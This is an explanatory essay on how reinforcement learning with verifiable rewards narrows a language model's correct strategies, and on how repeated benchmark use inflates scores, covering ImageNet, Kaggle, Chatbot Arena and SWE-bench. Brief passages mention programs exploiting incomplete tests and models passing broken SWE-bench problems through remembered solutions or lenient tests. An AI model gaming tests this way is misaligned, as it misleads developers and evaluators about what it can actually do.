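Developers need a reward model only when no one can write a program to check whether an answer is good. Many mathematics problems have known solutions, and many programming tasks come with tests. For these, a program can compare the model's final answer with the solution, or run the model's code against the tests, and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

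The checker is rarely wrong about the final answer, so the score stays close to the target no matter how long training lasts. Models trained this way can still lose variety, and that loss is easier to study here than in the earlier cases because the score contains so little error.

### Grading answers against one another

The most common training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It repeats four steps:

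1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

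| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A correct answer counts for more when it is rare in its group. But if all eight answers in a group are wrong, they provide no learning signal, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out. When the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so the model rarely learns from that problem.

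### What the check misses

The checker tests only the end of the answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call this an outcome-level reward and say it makes individual steps hard to credit. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a false step in an answer that happens to end correctly gets as much credit as a sound one. A faulty method that reliably produces the right number on some kinds of problem can earn that credit repeatedly.

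Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the untrained model had at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the untrained model had valid reasoning in five of six clear cases and the trained model in four of six.

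Lucky guesses matter more when a model gets many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues repeated their AIME comparison without the problems that looked easy to guess, and the pattern stayed much the same. Guessing is less of a problem for code, which has to pass every test, though programs can exploit incomplete tests, as they do in program evolution.

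### How the more common correct answer pulls ahead

Suppose a language model gives correct answer A with probability 0.5, correct answer B with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.4. It computes these probabilities from logits, each of which can be any real number, by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

The average reward is 0.6, so without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4 and the wrong one has −0.6. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show that a plain policy-gradient step changes each logit by

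step size × probability × advantage

With a step size of 1, A's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and B's by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, while the wrong answer's logit falls by 0.24. The ratio of A's probability to B's grows by a factor of e^0.16, from 5 to about 5.9, although both answers earn the same reward. Exact exponential reweighting doesn't multiply by the answer's probability, so both logits rise by 0.4 and the ratio stays at 5.

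The table continues both methods in small steps until only 1% of the answers are wrong.

| Wrong answers | B under plain policy gradient | Ratio of A to B | B under exact reweighting | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 5 | 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 9% | 7 | 13% | 5 |
| 10% | 8% | 11 | 15% | 5 |
| 1% | 3% | 33 | 17% | 5 |

B ends up with less than a third of its original share, even though every B answer earned full marks. In practice, chance adds to the effect. When B has a probability of 0.1, 43% of groups of eight contain no B, so a run of such groups can reduce its share, as in genetic drift.

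In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same process in terms of errors. When training makes a wrong token less likely, the logits of the alternatives rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the freed probability goes to the alternative that was already most likely. In the example, penalising only the wrong answer gives the same changes, 0.20 for A and 0.04 for B. A model can therefore lose a correct alternative even when training only penalises mistakes.

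### Entropy and the plateau

Researchers usually track this narrowing with entropy, the average of −log p over the model's choices. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. In the example, it starts at 0.94 nats and falls to 0.19 under the plain policy gradient and to 0.50 under exact reweighting.

Cui and colleagues derive a rule for how entropy changes in a small step of plain policy gradient:

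change in entropy ≈ −step size × Cov(log p, p × advantage)

Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which happens when likely choices tend to have high values of p × advantage. A rare choice with a high advantage pushes entropy up. In the example, the covariance is 0.017, so a step of size 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.0017 nats. For exact reweighting, the covariance uses the advantage alone instead of p × advantage.

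In a training run that Cui and colleagues monitored, the covariance stayed positive throughout, and it was larger for easy problems, where the model's favourite answers were usually right. They also trained 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without measures to preserve entropy. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps used up 73% of the entropy that the models lost and brought 76% of the improvement. Across these runs, performance R on new problems and entropy H fitted

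R = −a·e^H + b

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. With invented values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, accuracy is 23% at an entropy of 1 and 34% at 0.5, and it can never exceed 40%, its value at zero entropy. Curves fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

The fit is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that the loss of entropy causes the plateau. Performance and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve may connect them even if neither limits the other. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) derives the same curve for exact reweighting under simple assumptions about how many good strategies there are. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, because other researchers saw different patterns with other models or with training data from another source.

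### Solving a problem in k attempts

A model that has lost some correct answers may do better on one attempt and worse on many. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To estimate this from n sampled answers of which c are correct, they calculate the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain a correct one:

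1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n.

Suppose training changes a model's solve rates on two problems from 0.30 and 0.02 to 0.90 and 0.

| Attempts k | Average pass@k before training | Average pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The trained model is almost three times as good on a single attempt, but the original overtakes it at seven attempts. The trained model is the better choice for a user who wants one answer, while the original is better for a user who can check 128 answers or a developer looking for a starting point for more training.

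The example with answers A and B does not explain such a fall, because the chance of solving that problem rose from 60% to 99%. Liu proves that no solve rate would fall if every problem had its own policy and training followed the exact gradient. In this analysis, pass@k can drop only if problems share something, so that improving on one can hurt another.

In Liu's model, different problems share a set of strategies. Say 90% of the training problems are of one kind and 10% are of another. The model being trained uses one strategy 30% of the time, which solves only the first kind, and another 2% of the time, which solves only the second. The rest of the time it fails. The first strategy then earns an average reward of 0.9 over all problems, and the second earns 0.1. Exact reweighting with a total strength of 5 raises the solve rate on the first kind from 30% to 97% and lowers it on the second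 from 2% to 0.1%. Exact reweighting preserves the ratio between strategies that earn the same average reward, but these two don't, because the first is useful more often. A model that recognised each kind of problem and chose its strategy accordingly could avoid the loss.

Liu also proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any gain in pass@1 must lower the solve rate on at least one problem. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, pass@1 can rise without lowering any solve rate. Liu concludes that reinforcement cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, but this assumes a fixed set of strategies, and training might discover new ones.

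### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the starting models generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, as it trained on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

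| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but by only three on new ones, and they lowered pass@256 on new problems by more than four points. Stopping early would have avoided most of the loss. Not every training algorithm caused such a loss. In a comparison of six, Reinforce++ produced a model that scored slightly higher than the starting model at 256 attempts.

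Yue and colleagues also listed which AIME 2024 problems each model could solve with many attempts. The starting model solved 23 of the 30, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. On a set of programming problems, however, the trained model solved one that the starting model missed. The starting model also tended to assign high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that training mostly made existing ways of reasoning more frequent. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's answers beat its starting model at every number of attempts.

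*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses concentrate on problems the starting model rarely solves. This is consistent with training on groups of eight answers, because a correct answer to such a problem seldom appears in a group, so training seldom reinforces it.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) came to the opposite conclusion after much longer training. It reports that the trained models consistently beat the starting models across many values of k, including on tasks where the starting model failed on every attempt. The gain depended on how well the starting model already did and on how long training lasted. NVIDIA, whose researchers developed ProRL, reports sustained gains in both pass@1 and pass@k for a second version. But longer training alone eventually reached another plateau, and NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, samples more answers per problem.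 If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 128 answers has only an 8% chance of containing no correct answer.

*AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. Only the trained model solved 33 of the problems, and only the starting model solved one. With just eight attempts, the trained model solved 88.2%. The gap between the models narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might solve some of the 33 with more attempts. But the trained model clearly did not lose coverage at any number of attempts that *AuXSpec* tested.

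The two sides therefore disagree less about the measurements than about how far they generalise. Yue and colleagues show that training can narrow coverage in many models. ProRL and *AuXSpec* are counterexamples to the stronger claim that it always does. The experiments differ in task, starting model and length of training, so they can't show which difference decides the outcome. A model that fails a problem in 256 attempts may still be able to solve it, but a solution that appears once in a million attempts has no practical use unless a user can generate and check that many.

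### Evolving the model instead

The narrowing might depend on how GRPO learns. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared it with a method that scores altered copies of the model:

1. Make 32 copies of the model and add small random changes to the parameters of each.
2. Let every copy answer problems, and calculate its reward.
3. Standardise the rewards, much as GRPO does within a group.
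4. Average the random changes, weighted by the standardised rewards, and move the original model in that direction.

Because the copies differ, they may succeed on different problems. If one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%, taking one answer from each gives a 91% chance that at least one is correct. Taking two answers from a single model that solves it half the time gives 75%. But only one model remains after the update, and Ba and colleagues prove that it keeps the benefit only under certain conditions.

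They gave both methods the same amount of computation. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks. They trained a fourth on harder mathematics and evaluated it on four mathematics tests. The table gives average pass@1 followed by average pass@32.

| Model | Start | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
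| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion, harder training | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO always did better than evolution strategies with one attempt and worse with 32. After training on GSM8K, GRPO did worse than the starting model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. After training on the harder problems, its average was slightly above the starting model's. The choice of training problems may therefore matter as much as the algorithm.

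Many of the differences are only about a point, and Ba and colleagues did not test more than 32 attempts. Evolution strategies also gained less on pass@1, and lost half a point for the largest model. Part of their advantage in coverage could come from having trained less far, since Yue and colleagues found coverage declining as pass@1 rose. But that cannot explain why the average pass@32 with evolution strategies finished above the starting model's in all four cases.

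Applying the methods one after the other gave mixed results. In the harder setting, evolution strategies followed by GRPO scored 52.3 with one attempt and 79.2 with 32. This kept most of GRPO's gain and gave the best coverage of any approach. For the Llama model, the same order lowered pass@32 to 76.5, below the score for GRPO alone.

### What entropy leaves out

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) makes a case for preserving entropy. It found that entropy was higher at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and where a model checks or corrects itself. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with a severe loss of entropy were also worse at estimating how likely their answers were to be right.

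However, entropy includes uncertainty about wrong answers. Suppose a model gives correct answers A and B 30% of the time each and four different wrong answers 10% of the time each, so its entropy is 1.64 nats. One training method removes all the errors and leaves A and B at 50% each, which lowers the entropy to 0.69 nats. Another moves all of B's share to A and leaves the errors unchanged, which lowers the entropy to 1.23 nats. The first method reduces entropy more, although only the second loses a correct answer.

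Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested the measure in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* by training Qwen models of two sizes with GRPO and five variants. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues designed, slow the loss of entropy. A language model took the correct answers with valid reasoning and grouped them by main strategy, and people audited the grouping. Yu and colleagues then calculated an effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy across the groups. Five equally common strategies count as 5, while three with shares of 90%, 5% and 5% count as about 1.5.

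The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, pass@64 on one of them, and the effective number of strategies as a share of the starting model's.

| Method | 3B: accuracy | 3B: pass@64 | 3B: strategies kept | 7B: accuracy | 7B: pass@64 | 7B: strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.1% | 92.8% | 100% | 19.5% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 24.4% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 31.7% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
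| DAPO | 24.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 33.4% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 28.6% | – | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 23.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 35.7% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 31.0% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 24.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% | 31.4% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Lower entropy did not always mean lower accuracy. In the smaller model, Clip-Cov had the highest accuracy despite ending with one of the lowest entropies. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its accuracy was about the same as GRPO's. But GTPO also had the lowest pass@64 and kept the fewest strategies, so a near-total loss of entropy was still a sign of reduced coverage.

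Every trained model with a usable result lost some of its correct strategies, though the smaller model lost almost none when trained with EP-GRPO. Methods that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64. But four of the six trained 3B models had a slightly higher pass@64 than the starting model, so losing strategies did not always mean solving fewer problems. A model can lose one strategy for a problem and still solve it with another.

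In the same experiments, the covariance rule correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved models. The mechanism behind entropy changes is thus well understood, but it is unclear what those changes mean. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single model family, so the small differences between methods could easily change in another run.

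### Remedies, judged by their results

Cui and colleagues tried to preserve entropy by rewarding it. Small rewards had little effect, and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate value kept entropy stable without improving accuracy. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilised entropy, but it made the model worse.

Their own methods act only on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. In one model, the top 0.02% of tokens contributed 5.65 on average, compared with 0.003 across all tokens. Clip-Cov leaves some randomly chosen high-covariance tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. In a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 38.6% with GRPO to 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 45.8% to 50.3% and 52.2%, respectively.

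The comparison by Yu and colleagues is less encouraging. Clip-Cov beat GRPO only in the smaller model, and KL-Cov beat GRPO only in the larger one. The larger Clip-Cov run also broke down late in training. Its accuracy on one test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as the answers ran to the length limit without giving a final result. The figures in the table come from before this failure. KL-Cov had a higher pass@64 than GRPO at both sizes, by 0.6 and 1.0 points, which is some evidence that it helps with coverage.

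Developers can also train directly on pass@k. A small increase in a problem's solve rate p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 8, that factor is 6.9 for a problem solved 2% of the time, 0.66 for one solved 30% of the time, and practically zero at 90%. Training on pass@k therefore gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves and less to those it has nearly mastered. Within a single problem, though, the new objective only rescales the same gradient, so answer A still pulls ahead of answer B. And if a group contains no correct answer, there is still no success to reinforce. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this method, so their results cannot show whether it works better than the other remedies.

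Wang and colleagues instead use the starting model as a record of plausible alternatives. When an answer is wrong, their method lowers the probability of each of its tokens and raises the total probability of the starting model's eight most probable tokens at that point, excluding the wrong one. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, it does not require the model to copy the starting model's exact probabilities, so the model can still become confident when it is right. The table gives average pass@1 followed by average pass@k on five mathematics tests, where k is 256 or 16 depending on the test.

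| Model | Start | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | Support constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4 / 71.9 | 42.7 / 70.6 | 37.8 / 72.9 | 43.6 / 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.7 / 77.0 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 44.5 / 75.1 | 50.7 / 78.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8 / 55.1 | 25.1 / 43.8 | 22.0 / 47.0 | 25.5 / 47.1 |

The constraint beat GRPO on both measures for all three models. For the two Qwen models, it also scored higher than the starting model at large k. For Llama, it recovered only about three of the 11 points that GRPO had lost, hardly more than the KL penalty did, though its accuracy on a single attempt was better. Of the three remedies, the constraint provides the best evidence that a change in training can improve accuracy and coverage together, but the size of the benefit depends on the model.

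*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* takes a related approach that adjusts training for each problem. The method trains the model normally on problems the starting model solves often enough, and keeps it close to its starting point on riskier ones. In a controlled test on 3,000 problems, this preserved rare correct answers that ordinary GRPO lost.

Liu's theorem implies that if every strategy were the only way to solve some problems, forbidding a decline on any problem would also prevent all improvement. The Qwen results do not contradict this, since average performance can rise while performance on some problems falls. But they show that ordinary GRPO lost more coverage than was necessary for its gain in accuracy.

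## Picking models on the same public test year after year

Developers usually show progress by reporting scores on a public test, or benchmark, and many teams may work on the same one for years. Each team tries variants of its model, publishes the one that scores best and borrows ideas from rivals who scored higher. The selector is therefore the whole research community. The target is accuracy on new questions of the same kind, but the score measures accuracy only on the questions in the test.

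### How far luck can raise the top score

Suppose 100 models take a test of 1,000 questions, and each would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly. A model's score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. The best of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 83.2%. The table shows how many percentage points above 80% the winner should score on average for other numbers of models and questions.

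| Questions in the test | Best of 10 models | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 50,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A longer test greatly reduces the role of luck in picking a winner, and comparing more models increases it surprisingly little. But running the winner again on the same questions would not show how much of its score was luck, because it would give the same answers. The error therefore repeats each time the test is reused, and later models can inherit it.

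### Building on earlier scores

The calculation assumes that nobody used one model's score to design the next. Teams normally do, and this adaptive reuse of the test can inflate scores much more.

Say a team starts with one of the 80% models and tries 100 changes, none of which makes it better or worse in general. Each change alters the answers to three test questions, and each altered answer is equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The team keeps a change only if the test score rises. Each attempt then adds 0.75 correct answers on average, so after 100 attempts the score has risen from 80% to about 87.5%, while the model's accuracy on new questions is still 80%.

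According to *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), the error on a test of n questions grows roughly as √(log k / n) when k models are chosen in advance, but it can grow as √(k/n) when models are chosen using earlier scores on the same test. Going from 100 models to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by about 1.4 and the second by 10.

### Showing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what a team can learn from the test. The organiser of a contest keeps the answers hidden and does the following with each submission:

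1. Score the new model on the hidden answers.
2. If it beats the team's previous best by more than a set step, show the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, show the previous best score again.

Each of the 100 changes in the example moves the true test score by at most 0.3 points, so with a step of one point, none would alter the displayed score and the team could not tell which to keep. Starting from 80%, the displayed score can improve at most 20 times, however many models the team submits. The error therefore stays small, growing at most as the cube root of log k / n. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than the square root of log k / n.

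The drawback of the Ladder is that a team gets no credit for a real improvement smaller than the step until it adds further improvements. A second version sets the step automatically, using the standard error of the difference between two submissions.

Blum and Hardt ran this version of the Ladder on 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. It changed the order of only a few of the top ten, and the differences from Kaggle's ranking were not statistically significant. That contest had little overfitting, so the experiment shows that the Ladder does little harm but not that it was needed. In a simulated attack on a test with 4,000 labels, Kaggle's method produced strongly inflated scores and the Ladder did not.

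A participant can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

### New photographs for old tests

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on two tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. If they had mostly been fitting the particular images in those tests, the best models should have lost their lead on new images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images to test this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

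They took 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 from the collection that had supplied the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images that had been uploaded to the photo site Flickr in a similar period to the originals. They repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. The table gives the accuracy of some of the models they tested.

| Model | Original test | New test | Rank, original → new |
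|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Best model (PyramidNet) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 → 24 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| Best model (PNASNet) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 → 65 |

Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test. The ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress. Yet the models' ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the original test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If later models had owed their gains to fitting the old images, these figures would have been below 1. The Fisher-vector method, which predates the neural networks in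 the table, lost about as much accuracy on ImageNet as the best model, although it had been tuned far less.

### Why every model did worse

Chance cannot explain the drop, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one percentage point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. For ImageNet, they had shown candidate photographs to online workers and recorded the share who agreed that each photograph belonged to its category. They then built three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool.

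| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest share in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

Choosing different sets of correctly labelled photographs therefore changed accuracy by 14 points. However, the average share of workers who accepted a photograph was slightly lower in the original test, at 71%, than in the new test, even though the new test was much harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) attributes part of this discrepancy to measurement noise. About ten workers judged each new photograph, so a photograph accepted by seven of them might have a true share of 60% or 80%. The lower value is more likely if the pool contains more doubtful photographs than clear ones. Matching the measured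 shares can then fill the new test with photographs that are harder than they appear, which is the one-round selection effect applied to test questions.

A harder test can lower every score and keep the ranking. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration, each image has a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. Its accuracy is

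Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the value inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier. A fall of 0.35 would take ImageNet classifiers with accuracies of 82.9%, 78.3% and 35.1% to 72.6%, 66.7% and 23.2%. The measured values were 72.2%, 67.0% and 24.1%.

The experiment cannot rule out that overfitting from repeated use of the old test inflated all the models' scores by about the same amount, since that would also have left the ranking intact. To check for this, researchers need a second test that was drawn at random from the same pool and kept unused, which Kaggle's contests provide.

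### Public and private scores on Kaggle

In most contests, Kaggle randomly divides the test questions into a public and a private part. Participants see only their public scores during the contest, and the private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. It compared scores instead of ranks because many entries have nearly equal scores, so small random differences can reorder them even if nobody has overfitted.

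In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within two points, and either score was about as likely to be the higher one. Five contests had larger gaps. In one, the split between public and private test data was not properly random. The others had very small tests or test data from only seven people.

Overfitting should be worst among the entries with the highest public scores. Roelofs and colleagues examined the top tenth of entries separately in the four contests with the most submissions, one of which had received more than 35,000. Two contests showed hardly any gap between public and final scores. Public scores were about one point too high in a contest to predict insurance purchases, and too low by a similar amount in a speech-recognition contest. Statistical tests found more unexpectedly large gaps among top entries than among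 teams' first submissions, as selection would produce, but the gaps were small.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test questions as a reasonable safeguard. In the earlier calculation, a test of that size limits the expected excess for the best of 100 models to one point.

### Why the damage stayed small

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without intending to. Researchers who use the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the best one so far, and ignore small differences, learn little about its particular questions.

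Another explanation is that the models resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened on only 62%.

Models that make the same mistakes get lucky or unlucky together, so picking the highest score selects less for luck. In the example with 100 models, any two would agree on about 68% of the questions if their mistakes were independent. If they agreed on 87% instead, the winner's score would exceed its true accuracy by about 2.0 points on average, down from 3.2. Mania and colleagues calculate that a test of ImageNet's size, 50,000 images, can measure about 257,000 models chosen in advance, with 95% confidence that every score is within one point of the model's true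 accuracy. Allowing for similarity raises that number about fourfold. They also prove that similarity can help when researchers use earlier test results to choose which models to test next.

Lack of variety thus makes the score more trustworthy here. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to decide between similarity and the implicit Ladder, and both may have contributed.

### Choosing among private variants

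Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of language models. Users type their own prompts, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. Developers can't simply memorise the test, because it has no fixed list of questions and new prompts arrive daily, but they can still choose models by their scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants in the Arena shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.

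Two identical copies of a Cohere model, entered to measure the effect of luck alone, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the ranking, correctly notes that the 17-point difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlap. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. The margins were about ±21 points. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

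LMArena estimates a smaller excess, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as the released model collects fresh votes. If the old votes still count, the excess halves when the number of votes doubles and keeps shrinking after that. LMArena also rejects a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points, because the result depends on how much they assumed the variants' scores would differ. Their paper also reports a gain of only about 50 points from 20 variants, so neither 100 nor 50 points is a good estimate of what companies gained.

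Fresh votes remove luck from a model's score but leave any real advantage the model has with the Arena's voters. LMArena regards choosing the best variant as a legitimate use of the ranking, which is reasonable if the voters' preferences match the developer's target. If voters like a style that doesn't make the model more useful, more votes will only measure that preference more precisely.

Singh and colleagues tested how far a model can adapt to the Arena by training on its data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena objects that the result may not carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and a language model judges the answers.

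Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to, say, three private variants at a time. LMArena replied that any developer may test multiple variants, subject to capacity. For developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The fresh votes would help correct scores that were high by luck, but the unpublished scores would remain hidden.

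### A coding test and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model must write a code change that passes tests it hasn't seen. OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version, and it became a standard measure of progress in coding.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty marking as one of two reasons. Engineers checked 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

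The other reason is that models had seen problems and solutions during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some of the original solutions. Having seen the solutions also helped models pass the faulty tests, since a model that remembers the original solution may know the function name the test requires.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The faulty problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. Progress may therefore have slowed partly because few fair problems were left to solve.

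OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives a simpler reason for the move: models were approaching the ceiling of earlier tests. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken.

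A model that passed only the sound problems could score at most 70%, so the best models must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that accept incomplete solutions. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

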